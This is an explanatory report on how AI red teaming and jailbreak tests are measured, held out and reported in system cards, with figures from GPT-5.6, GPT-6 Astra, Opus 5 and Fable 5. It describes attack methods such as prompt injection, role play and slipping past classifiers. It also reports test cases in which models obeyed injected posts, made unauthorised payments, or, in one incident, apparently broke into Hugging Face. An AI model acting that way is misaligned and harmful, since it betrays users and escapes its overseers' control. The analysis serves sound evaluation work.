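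Attack success rates can also depend on whether the attacker must use the same attack for every request. If five jailbreak templates each work on a different 20 of 100 requests, the rate is 100 percent when the attacker may choose a template for each request, but 20 percent when researchers report the best single template. Papers have used "Top-1" for both rates.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 shows how far an attack's success rate per attempt can differ from its success rate per scenario. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts at prompt injection in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, it succeeded in 0.56 percent of attempts, and at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or about a third. The per-attempt rate is more useful to a company worried about random exposure to malicious web pages, while the per-scenario rate matters more if an attacker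 can keep trying.

Success rates per attempt and per scenario can rank systems differently. In a companion test where the models operated a computer through its screen, 6.21 percent of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded without extended thinking and 7.14 percent with it. But at least one attack succeeded in nine of the 14 scenarios without extended thinking and in seven with it.

The success rate over repeated tries can't be calculated reliably from the single-try rate. The calculation assumes that tries are independent, which they seldom are, so it can also overstate an attacker's chances. In the test of 1,130 stored attacks, a single attempt succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, 3.1 percent of the time. Independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once in 15 attempts about 38 percent of the time, but Anthropic measured 20.0 percent. The successes are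 probably concentrated in a few weak scenarios, so further tries elsewhere achieve little.

### Errors by the judge

Even two rates that count the same thing can mislead if the judge makes mistakes. Let α be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. The rate that testers should expect to measure, if they take one answer per request, is then:

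measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems whose true attack success rate is 0.5. The judge is right about 80 percent of answers from either system, yet the measured rate is 0.46 for System A and 0.60 for System B because the judge makes different kinds of errors on each. For A, it catches 76 percent of real successes and wrongly flags 16 percent of failures, which gives 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. For B, it catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent, which gives 0.60. A buyer comparing the measured rates would pick A, although the true rates are the same.

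Testers who know the judge's TPR and FPR can correct the measured rate by subtracting the FPR and dividing by the difference between the TPR and FPR. For B, (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 gives the true rate of 0.5. This requires checking the judge separately on each system, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers rarely report such checks.

The problem also occurs in published studies. In one study of a jailbreak, a rule-based judge rated it successful on 24 percent of goals against Claude Haiku and 40 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT put the figures at 64 and 36 percent, reversing the order. Strings of nonsense characters can also make a target model give rambling answers that some judges count as harmful. HarmBench reported that the measured success rate fell as answers got longer. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect judge error here too, because adding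 text to the end of a harmful answer seldom makes it harmless.

Some of the prompts used to test models may not ask for anything harmful. Chu and colleagues' list of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the list's ten prompts about political activities and judged that answering only one would clearly have broken the OpenAI policy on which the category was based, while seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. High attack success rates in that category are therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

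Comparing categories has a similar weakness. A list may contain easy questions about adult content and very hard ones about hate speech. A higher rate for adult content would then reflect the difficulty of the questions as much as the model.

### Whether a fixed test can be red teaming

Automation makes red teaming harder to distinguish from safety benchmarking, as Chouldechova and colleagues note. In the system cards of July 2026, Anthropic put its replay of 1,130 stored attacks under "External Red Teaming", while OpenAI gave the name "Dynamic Benchmarks" to a test in which a simulated user holds long, adversarial conversations about mental health that change with the model's answers. If adaptation separates red teaming from benchmarking, Anthropic's replay was a benchmark and OpenAI's test was red teaming.

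People who would keep fixed tests out of red teaming can argue that an attacker learns from a refusal and tries something else, which a fixed test leaves out. Scores on a fixed test can also become misleading, because developers repair the weaknesses they know about and the score improves, while an attack that isn't on the list works as well as before. With GPT-5.6, for example, the success rate of the best attack from OpenAI's own search fell to zero, but AISI still expected more jailbreaks. Anthropic took a related view in 2024, when it called red teaming a "qualitative approach" that can lead to automated, quantitative tests. On that view, a company builds the benchmark afterwards from what the red team found.

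The opposing case is that human exercises lack scale and repeatability. Mazeika and colleagues wrote in 2024 that manual red teaming "simply cannot explore the full range" of situations a model might meet. Repeatability matters when a company wants to know whether a new version is safer. Anthropic could compare Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 because both faced the same stored attacks, and the chance of a successful injection within 15 attacks fell from 5.5 percent to 2.0 percent. If a different human team had attacked each model, the change could have come from the teams as well as the models.

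Scale and repeatability are strong reasons to run fixed tests but weaker reasons to call them red teaming. An attacking model can hold thousands of conversations and adapt in each, so scale doesn't require a fixed test. Adaptive tests can also keep much of the repeatability. HarmBench shows that researchers can hold the goals, the judge and the rules constant while the attacks vary.

The most workable way to separate red teaming from benchmarking is to ask whether the target's answers can change the next attempt. Fixed questions and stored attacks would then be benchmarks, even though stored attacks come from earlier red teaming. The first half million questions that Perez and colleagues generated would not count as red teaming, despite the title of their paper, but their reinforcement learning attacker would. Petri's auditor would also count, judged by its method alone. A security expert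 who typed in a list of known jailbreaks and recorded the results would be running a benchmark.

Some tests are hard to classify as adaptive or not. Gray Swan's attacker in the coding test had learned from attacking an earlier set of models before Anthropic ran it against Opus 5. Its low success rate on Opus 5 is therefore closer to a result from stored attacks than to one from an attacker trained on Opus 5 itself, and it may understate what such an attacker would achieve. Benchmarks that developers rebuild from their models' past mistakes also adapt in a sense, over months and between versions. It seems best to apply the distinction within one test of one target, because otherwise almost everything would count as adaptive.

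Putting the line there doesn't determine which test is harder to pass. The company in the chatbot example ran 500 requests once each and counted 490 refusals. Suppose each refused request has a 1 percent chance of succeeding each time someone resends it. Resending each one 50 times, unchanged, would get about 190 of the 490 through at least once. That would still be a benchmark, but the company would learn more from it than from an afternoon of clever rewording by two employees, which would be red teaming.

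## Red teaming to make training data versus independent assessment

An attack on a model leaves a record of what the attacker typed and how the model answered. A developer can train the model on the successful attacks so that it resists similar ones. An outside evaluator can count the successes and failures and report how well the model held up. People call both activities red teaming, but their requirements differ. Training benefits from as many attacks as possible, and the developer should study them closely. An assessment needs attacks that the developer hasn't studied and an evaluator with no stake in the result.

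### How attacks become training data

The Anthropic attacks that *STAR* used for comparison came from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to discover, measure and reduce a chatbot's harmful outputs all at once. The researchers recruited 324 US crowdworkers, who held open-ended conversations with the chatbot and tried to make it misbehave. After each message, the chatbot produced two answers and the worker picked the more harmful one. The researchers did not define "harmful" and left that judgment to the workers.

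The researchers used the workers' choices from attacks on one large version of the chatbot to train a preference model, which scores an answer by how harmless the workers would probably find it. They then made safer versions in two ways. In rejection sampling, the chatbot writes 16 answers and the worker sees only the two with the best scores. In reinforcement learning, the researchers retrained the chatbot to write answers that score well. Crowdworkers attacked these versions too, and Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks so that others could study them, build classifiers or automate the attacks. It accepted that somebody could also use the data to train a more harmful model.

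Showing workers two answers produced the pairs the preference model needed, but it also gave them twice as many chances to catch a bad answer. An ordinary user sees one answer, so the exercise probably overstated how often the same messages would cause harm in normal use. About 50 workers wrote 80 percent of the attacks. Some workers, who were paid per task, filled in a template that asked for insults beginning with a given letter. The released attacks contained no examples of asking the chatbot to play a malevolent character, although Anthropic's staff knew that this method worked.

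The scoring caused a further problem. According to the preference model's harmlessness scores, the versions retrained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew larger, but the workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size. Ganguli and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning explicitly aimed to maximise this harmlessness score, so some of the improvement was to be expected, even though the attacks on the retrained versions were new.

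Software has since taken over much of this work. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that generated attacks "can be used for training or evaluation". OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated attackers that look for ways to hijack the company's browser agent so that engineers can patch the vulnerabilities.

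OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) gives the fullest recent account of the loop. It describes an attacking model, also called GPT-Red, that the company trained together with a group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward when an attack such as a prompt injection worked, and the defenders earned one when they resisted and still finished their task. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. One class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

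GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's "direct" prompt injections, OpenAI's term for a user's attempts to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI ran these attacks in settings it had kept out of training, but GPT-Red had also supplied the training attacks. The figure therefore shows that GPT-5.6 Sol resists GPT-Red in unfamiliar settings, but is weaker evidence about other attackers. OpenAI also checked that the model had not become safer just by refusing more, which matters because the chatbots that were hardest to attack in the 2022 exercise tended to evade questions.

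### Holding attacks back

Suppose the company in the chatbot example has 1,000 attacks meant to make its chatbot produce malware. The attacks use ten methods, such as role play or translation into a rare language, with 100 attacks per method, and 300 of the 1,000 succeed. Before training, the company holds out 360 attacks, meaning it keeps them out of the training data. These are all 200 attacks from two methods and a random 20 from each of the other eight. The company trains the chatbot on the remaining 640 and then runs all 1,000 again.

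| Attacks | Number | Successes before training | Successes after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 640 | 192 (30%) | 6 (1%) |
| Held out, but using methods that appear in training | 160 | 48 (30%) | 8 (5%) |
| Held out, using methods that do not appear in training | 200 | 60 (30%) | 44 (22%) |
| All | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 58 (6%) |

If the company had trained on every attack, it would have seen only a rate of about 1 percent. That figure shows the training took effect, but criminals aren't limited to attacks from the company's files. The 5 percent is a reasonable estimate for new attacks that use familiar methods. The 22 percent is the best estimate for attacks that use new methods, although it comes from only two and might have been quite different with another two. It may also be too low, because the testers wrote these attacks for the old chatbot and a criminal would adapt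 to the new one.

The held-out attacks soon stop being useful as a test. The company will want to fix the 44 remaining failures, and once it trains on them, it has no unseen attacks left. Even using the scores to choose between models makes the test less reliable. Suppose the company trains five versions, each with a true failure rate of 22 percent, and releases the one that does best on the 200 attacks. By luck alone, that version's measured rate would typically be about 19 percent. The next release needs new attacks, preferably from people who didn't write the old ones.

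A random holdout is also less reliable if the collection contains near-copies, because one copy may end up in training and another in the test. Published datasets can contain such near-copies. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets for red teaming language models. One of them had found that most entries in BeaverTails, a well-known set of harmful questions, reworded the same harmful actions. Another saw similar repetition in the AdvBench dataset.

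The interviews suggest that researchers often mix the two roles. Ten of the 22 participants reused existing datasets, collectively using them to build new attacks, train models and support evaluation. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare four major datasets, including Anthropic's 2022 collection. Anyone can download such a collection, so a researcher who tests a model on it has to ask whether the developer trained on it first. Some participants chose a familiar dataset so that they could make fair comparisons with earlier papers that had used it.

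The participants had different ideas of what the work was for. One said, "We really care about fixing vulnerabilities after red teaming", while another assessed whether models met the requirements of the EU AI Act. A third, who ran jailbreaking competitions, called full coverage "a moving target" because new exploits will always appear. Fifteen participants were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the study can't show how staff at the large developers see the two roles.

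### Old and new attacks on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rated it as its first model with "Critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports regression tests, which repeat attacks that worked in the past to check that a repaired weakness has not returned, and searches for new attack techniques. Jailbreaks that testers had previously reported for hacking tasks produced no qualifying exploits on the benchmark ExploitBench, and neither did systematic variations on known attacks. The searches for new techniques did find more jailbreaks, which got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and continued testing them.

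The regression tests are worth running because retraining a model can undo an earlier repair. They correspond to the 1 percent in the invented example, while the new searches help assess the risk from attackers who try something else. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the same day, mentions the regression tests and the new rounds of attack but leaves out the additional jailbreaks. A reader of this shorter document could easily conclude that the new rounds found nothing.

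Astra's card also shows how to use a held-out attacker. OpenAI tested the bare model on a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of which came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Astra refused 91.5 percent of those about hacking. Even if all its failures were in the held-out half, it would have refused 83 percent there, so memorising attacks can't fully explain the result. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent, but the comparison favours Astra because, as OpenAI notes, the attackers designed these prompts to break earlier models.

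Two tests of indirect prompt injection, in which the attack is hidden in outside material, show different amounts of improvement in Astra. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, the rate of resistance rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent with Astra, so failures became about 18 times rarer. Gray Swan used 1,810 stored attacks from its own competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5 percent for Astra. If those attempts are treated as independent, the success rate per attempt fell only by a factor of about three and a half. Astra clearly improved on both tests, but much more on OpenAI's, which was built around the kind of attacker that OpenAI trains against.

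### What independence requires

OpenAI uses different terms for the two purposes. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence about them. It uses "red teaming" for work that stress-tests safeguards in detail and supplies data for developing evaluations. Four outside private firms did red teaming in this sense on Astra, sending OpenAI the transcripts of their attacks so that it could reproduce and fix the weaknesses.

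An evaluator's independence depends on who pays, who chooses what to test, what access the developer gives and who decides what to publish. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with assessors that settle some of these points. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has published its own terms based on AEF-1, a standard it helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes terms for evaluators who work inside a developer's offices.

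| Question | OpenAI, 2025 | SecureBio | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | OpenAI offers payment or credits to every assessor, never dependent on the result | Developers fund some assessments; SecureBio discloses this | The parties agree terms on independence in advance |
| Who chooses the scope? | Outside teams apply their own methods in independent evaluations | SecureBio chooses its methods | At least monitoring of internal AI agents, limits on those agents, and model alignment |
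| What access? | Versions ready for release by default, with deeper access where needed | It asks for versions near release and versions without safeguards, and reports any shortfall | The same as employees who do similar work |
| Who may publish? | Assessors, after OpenAI reviews and approves the text | SecureBio, after developers point out confidential information | Evaluators, at least quarterly; developers may redact only sensitive information |

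None of these arrangements would satisfy a strict test of financial independence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) holds that society benefits when evaluators have no commercial or contractual ties to developers. But evaluators have to sign a contract to see an unreleased model, so early access and complete independence are hard to combine. Making payment independent of the result removes evaluators' most direct incentive to please developers, but not their wish to be invited back. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) identifies this dependence on companies' goodwill as a potential conflict of interest.

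Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers pool money in a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum organising the first contributions. This would loosen the financial link between one developer and one evaluator. It would do less to make evaluators independent of the industry if the Forum, which the developers founded, also chose them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money, allocating it and selecting qualified evaluators as separate design questions.

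The choice of scope can change the result as much as money does. In Astra's card, OpenAI's tests of the model's own refusals gave safety scores of 0.998 on severe biological requests and 0.970 on dual-use ones. SecureBio used its own requests and found that Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9 percent of those it should have refused. The results are compatible because the requests differed and a model can answer safely without refusing. But a buyer who saw only OpenAI's scores would think less harmful material was getting through than SecureBio's result suggests.

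Outsiders can also be limited to questions the developer has chosen. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment as a way to confirm developers' evaluations or claims, "where appropriate". An evaluator assigned to do that can miss problems outside those evaluations or claims, just as anyone testing for a named harm can miss other harms.

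Evaluators need access to the model and may need to hide their tests from its developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that most evaluators have the same access as ordinary users. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access and in what form. One participant in the 2026 interview study said that OpenAI had banned his lab from its programming interface because the lab's research involved generating harmful content, which violated the usage terms.

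OpenAI's *Early access terms* allow the company to review safety researchers' prompts and the model's outputs, for the stated purpose of enforcing the terms, and to withdraw access without notice. An evaluator whose attacks the developer can read has to trust the developer not to train on them. SecureBio therefore forbids developers to train on its tests, reports only summary scores, and keeps some tasks entirely private. It regularly compares results on private and shared tasks, since a model that does much better on the shared ones may have been trained on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August 2026 pilot that went further, using technical means to hide the evaluator's prompts from the developer. Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

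Keeping a test secret prevents outsiders from repeating it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, recommends as much transparency as possible and enough detail for others to replicate the work where feasible. As a compromise, SecureBio publishes its methods, settings and results but withholds the private tasks, so readers can judge the test's design but can't check the questions.

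The terms for publication are the hardest to reconcile. One of OpenAI's contract excerpts requires assessors to obtain written approval before they publish and treats outputs from unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt sets no limit on its grounds for refusing. SecureBio gives developers no authority to remove unfavourable findings, and it tells readers whether any redaction affects the conclusions. If a developer can veto reports, readers cannot tell whether the favourable ones are typical or were just the ones it approved.

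### Quality control and the problem of access

These conditions explain why some critics don't accept a developer's own red teaming as an assessment. In a keynote described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", which can bias the results. On this argument, developer-run exercises are a useful form of quality control for finding and repairing defects, but they give the public little independent evidence about the finished product. None of the six exercises in Feffer and colleagues' 2024 survey led a developer to withhold its model, which one might expect if the aim was to make repairs.

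Developers can reply that outsiders often can't do better. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if a malicious user retrained it. The company judged that few outsiders had the infrastructure for such experiments, so it ran them itself, asked outside experts to review the method, and changed the final procedure in response to their comments. In tests of Astra, OpenAI's own red teamers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, and they found new jailbreaks. The four outside firms could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attack, but they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

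Outsiders do lack access in many current exercises, but that is a weak reason for keeping the work in-house, because developers control much of that access. Outsiders with good access have found things that developers missed, as AISI did with GPT-5.6 and METR did during its three weeks inside Anthropic.

Poor access limited a second embedded assessment. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

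Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work inside the labs continuously. A developer would have to give reasons for withholding information, and evaluators could take serious unresolved concerns to its board or a similar oversight body. However, evaluators might see trade secrets, supporting them would take staff time, and those who share an office with developers for years may lose some of their independence. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting such evaluators. These commitments are voluntary, unlike the EU and Illinois rules that already give outsiders a formal role, and their value will depend on whether evaluators can publish findings that the company would rather keep private.

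## What system cards since GPT-4 have called red teaming

Most readers will learn how a developer tested a model from the developer's own system card until outside evaluators can publish freely. These cards have no fixed format, and the same heading can cover quite different work in different cards. Comparing them requires the same information about each: who the testers were, what they did, which version of the model they had, whether its safeguards were on, how many hours they spent or attempts they made, how they measured success, and which results the developer published. Few cards give all of this information, and some early ones include details that recent ones omit, such as how many people took part.

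### GPT-4 and the documents that followed it

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4 in March 2023. It had begun recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and worked with more than 50, from fields including cybersecurity, biological risk, law and education. They did stress testing, boundary testing and red teaming. OpenAI informally called all of this "red teaming" and cited the 2020 definition that Executive Order 14110 later echoed. The experts tested early versions of the model and later versions with some mitigations. Most of the published findings are examples that show harmful answers from an early version beside the launch version's answers to the same prompts.

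One group in OpenAI's expert red teaming of GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, did what evaluators would now call capability elicitation. The centre, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found that the versions it had were ineffective at this. It could not fine-tune the model for the task and never received the final version, which OpenAI acknowledged was better in some relevant respects. The result was therefore a lower bound on the abilities of versions that OpenAI did not release.

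OpenAI's red teaming was larger by August 2024, when it published the card for GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked in four phases from March to June. Ten people tried early versions in the first phase, and 65 tried near-final ones in the last, through the voice feature of the phone app. OpenAI asked testers to explore the model's abilities, look for new risks and stress-test mitigations, so the exercise combined elicitation, open-ended search and safeguard testing. In one conversation the model shouted "No!" and went on speaking in a voice that resembled the tester's. Few lists of harms written for text chatbots would have included this behavior. After the testing, OpenAI turned some of the testers' data into fixed test sets.

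Meta's July 2024 report on its Llama 3 models is an open-weight developer's equivalent of a system card. Meta's red team, which included specialists in cybersecurity, adversarial machine learning and several languages, repeatedly tried to get past the model's safety training. It succeeded by escalating gradually over a long conversation and by asking the model to play a character. Meta used the findings to improve its benchmarks and training data. In separate studies, which it called "uplift" tests, it measured whether the model helped volunteers with cyber attacks or with planning chemical and biological ones. NIST drafted a similar distinction that month between measuring abilities and red-teaming safeguards. The red team's results apply only to the model as Meta shipped it, because anyone can download the weights and retrain them.

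Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 gives most prominence to "automated red teaming", in which attacking models tried to elicit certain answers from Gemini, other models scored the answers, and the attacking models used the scores to improve. Their targets included answers that broke Google's policies and answers that were merely unhelpful, which a real opponent would have no reason to seek. For prompt injection, Google reported the share of 500 held-out scenarios in which an automated attack succeeded. A group outside the development team ran "assurance evaluations" on held-out data and gave the developers only general findings. This kept training material separate from assessment, much as recommended in the previous section, though both groups worked for Google.

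By December 2025, attack tests had become routine enough to be reported alongside ordinary evaluations. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, groups jailbreaks and prompt injection with hallucinations and health under "Baseline Model Safety Evaluations".

### The documents side by side

The table gives each developer's or tester's own word for the work where it matters. Several of the 2026 entries describe tests covered earlier.

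| Document | Activity | Version and safeguards | Testers | Effort disclosed | Measure and result disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, OpenAI, 2023 | "Red teaming": probing for risks, including self-replication | Early versions, then some with mitigations | More than 50 outside experts | Start date, no hours | Examples of bad answers; model ineffective at replicating |
| GPT-4o, OpenAI, 2024 | "Red teaming": exploring abilities, finding risks, stress-testing mitigations | Successive versions, the last in the phone app | More than 100 outside testers | Four phases, March to June | Examples, and test sets built from findings |
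| Llama 3, Meta, 2024 | "Red teaming": looking for ways past safety training | Models in development | Company specialists and invited experts | None given | Kinds of attack that worked |
| Gemini 2.5, Google, 2025 | "Automated red teaming" | The model, with no access to its internals | Google's attacking models | 500 scenarios for prompt injection | Share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded |
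| GPT-5.6, OpenAI, July 2026 | "Red-teaming for jailbreaks"; "external testing" by AISI | Product with safeguards on | OpenAI's software, four firms, AISI | Over 700,000 GPU hours; more than a month; often within hours | Tasks completed with the best automated attack fell from 10 percent to zero; firms' findings mitigated; AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated and human red teaming; "jailbreak evaluations" | Safeguards on for the searches, off for the evaluations | OpenAI, four firms | Scores at several numbers of attempts | OpenAI's testers found new jailbreaks; the firms found none that met its severity criteria |
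| Fable 5, Anthropic, June 2026 | "Red-teaming" of cyber safeguards; "expert red teaming" in biology | Safeguards on for cyber, some on a similar model; off for biology | Anthropic's software, bounty hunters, AISI, other specialists | A few hours to five days; up to about 100,000 attempts | Jailbreaks for single questions and tasks, none universal |
| Opus 5, Anthropic, July 2026 | "External Red Teaming": replay of 1,130 stored attacks; adaptive attacks on cyber safeguards | Safeguards on for the adaptive attacks | Automated attackers and three firms | About 16 and 100 hours for two firms, 150 attempts per task for the third | An injection worked within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time; the firms completed one cyber task |

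The effort column is the hardest to use because GPU hours, weeks of access, attempts per task and hours of skilled work can't be converted into one another. Nobody can tell from these documents whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 faced the harder attack. Even figures in the same unit can represent very different amounts of effort, since a month of access may mean a month's work or a weekend's.

Developers also carry results over from one version to another. OpenAI (2026) treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same model with more computation for each answer, and tests Pro separately only where it thinks the extra computation could change the risks. When Anthropic announced Fable 5, it similarly expected Fable 5's alignment to match that of Mythos 5 because the underlying model is the same. This reasoning is sound for a trait that depends on the weights,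 but it would be weak for jailbreaks because the two products have different safeguards.

System cards also change after release. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic edited its system card to describe different safeguards against using the model for frontier AI development. A test run the week before release might therefore have covered a version of the product that is no longer offered.

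### Outside reports on GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) puts abilities and safeguards under separate headings. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the card's overview says that the models resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and that OpenAI responded by adjusting their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. A reader who saw only the adjusted models' scores would not know about the regression, which Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting plainly.

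Outside testers published their own accounts within about two weeks, and neither is titled "red teaming". SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) calls the work an independent assessment. SecureBio got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later, and finished its report on 13 November. It tested the same underlying model in several configurations, including one without any biological safeguards and one with only the classifiers around the model switched off.

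One of SecureBio's benchmarks asks for help in getting dangerous DNA orders past the screening that synthesis companies use. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused these requests with the classifiers off, though it did refuse them with full production safeguards. After SecureBio reported the low refusal rate, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

Within four days, SecureBio found that the model was not refusing requests it should have refused by itself. The classifiers were stopping them, so the finished product refused every request throughout the testing, and SecureBio would have missed the problem if it had tested only that product. OpenAI relies on several layers so that an attacker who gets past one meets another. For these requests, the model's own refusals were nearly absent, and a trick that fooled the classifiers would probably have been enough.

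AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tests what the models can do. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, had its security design reviewed, and planted no deliberate way in. Both models solved it. AISI had the cyber safeguards disabled, and in the abstract it warns against the most common misreading of a capability test by stating that the results do not describe the public product.

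### Changes of meaning inside one card

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card uses "red teaming" in several senses. It separates a chapter called "Capabilities Assessment" from two later sections on red teaming "for Jailbreaks", but the term also appears in at least four other places with other meanings.

In the chapter on robustness, OpenAI scores GPT-5.6 Sol against jailbreaks in long conversations. It calls this test an evaluation, though it took the attackers' strategies from internal red-teaming exercises. The test is itself red teaming if the term means that the target's answers change the next attempt, because the software attackers can probe, adapt and escalate. OpenAI ran the test on the model without the classifiers. It reports that the model did about as well as its predecessors and describes the scores as "directional rather than definitive".

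In the chapter on abilities, OpenAI uses red teaming as evidence about biology. It says it used four scored evaluations, red teaming, external testing and earlier laboratory studies to conclude that the models might help novices create known threats. It also cites red teaming, along with three other evaluations, in concluding that the models fall short of its "Critical" level for biology. The section gives scores for all seven evaluations and summarizes SecureBio's findings, but it doesn't describe the red teaming or its results, so readers can't tell whether the red teamers agreed with the scores.

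Red teamers also supplied some of the prompts used to test whether the model refuses biological requests. On the severe ones, GPT-5.6 Sol answered safely 94.3 percent of the time, down from 95.8 percent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls this a slight regression. Like the jailbreak scores, these results cover the model alone.

The remaining use concerns novel biological threats. OpenAI wrote scenarios, shared them with a few trusted outsiders, and created six stand-in tasks for red teamers to attempt. It reports that the safeguards caught 93.5 percent of the "key prompts" these testers wrote. This is a rate per prompt, so it doesn't show what share of attackers failed. If a task took 20 key prompts and each had an independent 6.5 percent chance of slipping through, at least one would do so about 74 percent of the time, but all 20 almost never would. Which of these matters depends on how much an attacker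 gains from a single answer. In its threat model, OpenAI assumes that a weapon-maker needs repeated, tailored help, so frequent blocks or bans would be a serious obstacle.

OpenAI describes the work of four private firms under the heading "Third Party Red-teaming for Jailbreaks" and AISI's under "External Testing of Safeguards", though both sets of testers attacked the protected product with much the same inside access. A reader who used the contents page to find the red-teaming results would find an attack whose success rate had fallen to zero and findings that OpenAI had dealt with. The universal jailbreaks that AISI kept finding are in the next section, whose heading doesn't mention red teaming.

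GPT-6 Astra's card describes several tests designed to make the model fail, which OpenAI calls alignment evaluations. In one, the model had a browsing task but no internet connection, only a simulated message board whose posts urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to draw out bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts' instructions 52 percent of the time, and Astra never did. In another, OpenAI gave the models workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Without the usual policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in 18.8 percent of cases and Astra in 3.4 percent.

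These tests would probably have counted as red teaming under the 2023 card's informal usage. In the Astra card, OpenAI mostly reserves the term for people and software that attack the model to misuse or hijack it. This distinction makes sense because the model itself is the suspected source of trouble in the newer tests, but it makes comparing how much "red teaming" each card contains close to worthless.

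Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is at least as varied in its use of the term. In the section on how the company assesses risk, third-party expert red teaming is one source of evidence about dangerous abilities, along with automated evaluations and trials that measure how much the model helps people. In the cyber sections, red teaming means trying to break the safeguards, and the card lists internal red teaming and a bug bounty under robustness testing. The term also appears in the name of Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, on which Anthropic reports Mythos 5's result.

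The card also mentions crowdworkers, who help with choosing between answers, safety evaluation and "adversarial testing". In 2022, Anthropic's researchers used the term "red teaming" for very similar work in the title of their paper.

Anthropic states for each test whether it used Mythos 5 or Fable 5, which removes much of the confusion about versions, but "safeguards on" still needs some interpretation. When a classifier stops a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app tells the user. The API, by default, blocks the request and returns a reason. An attacker using the app may therefore get nothing from Fable 5 but still get a useful answer from Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers pass those tasks to Opus 4.8. A test that counts only Fable 5's answers measures how well Anthropic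 protects its newest model's abilities, but not how much hacking help a customer can get overall.

### Three claims about jailbreaks

Developers often summarize such tests in a sentence saying, in effect, that testers tried hard and found nothing serious. The three examples that follow are probably all true.

#### Thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak

In June 2026, when the US government's order forced Fable 5 offline, Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours on the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. This supports only the conclusion that no tester had found a single method that unlocks most or all hacking tasks. The result is useful because hacking with an AI agent takes many steps.

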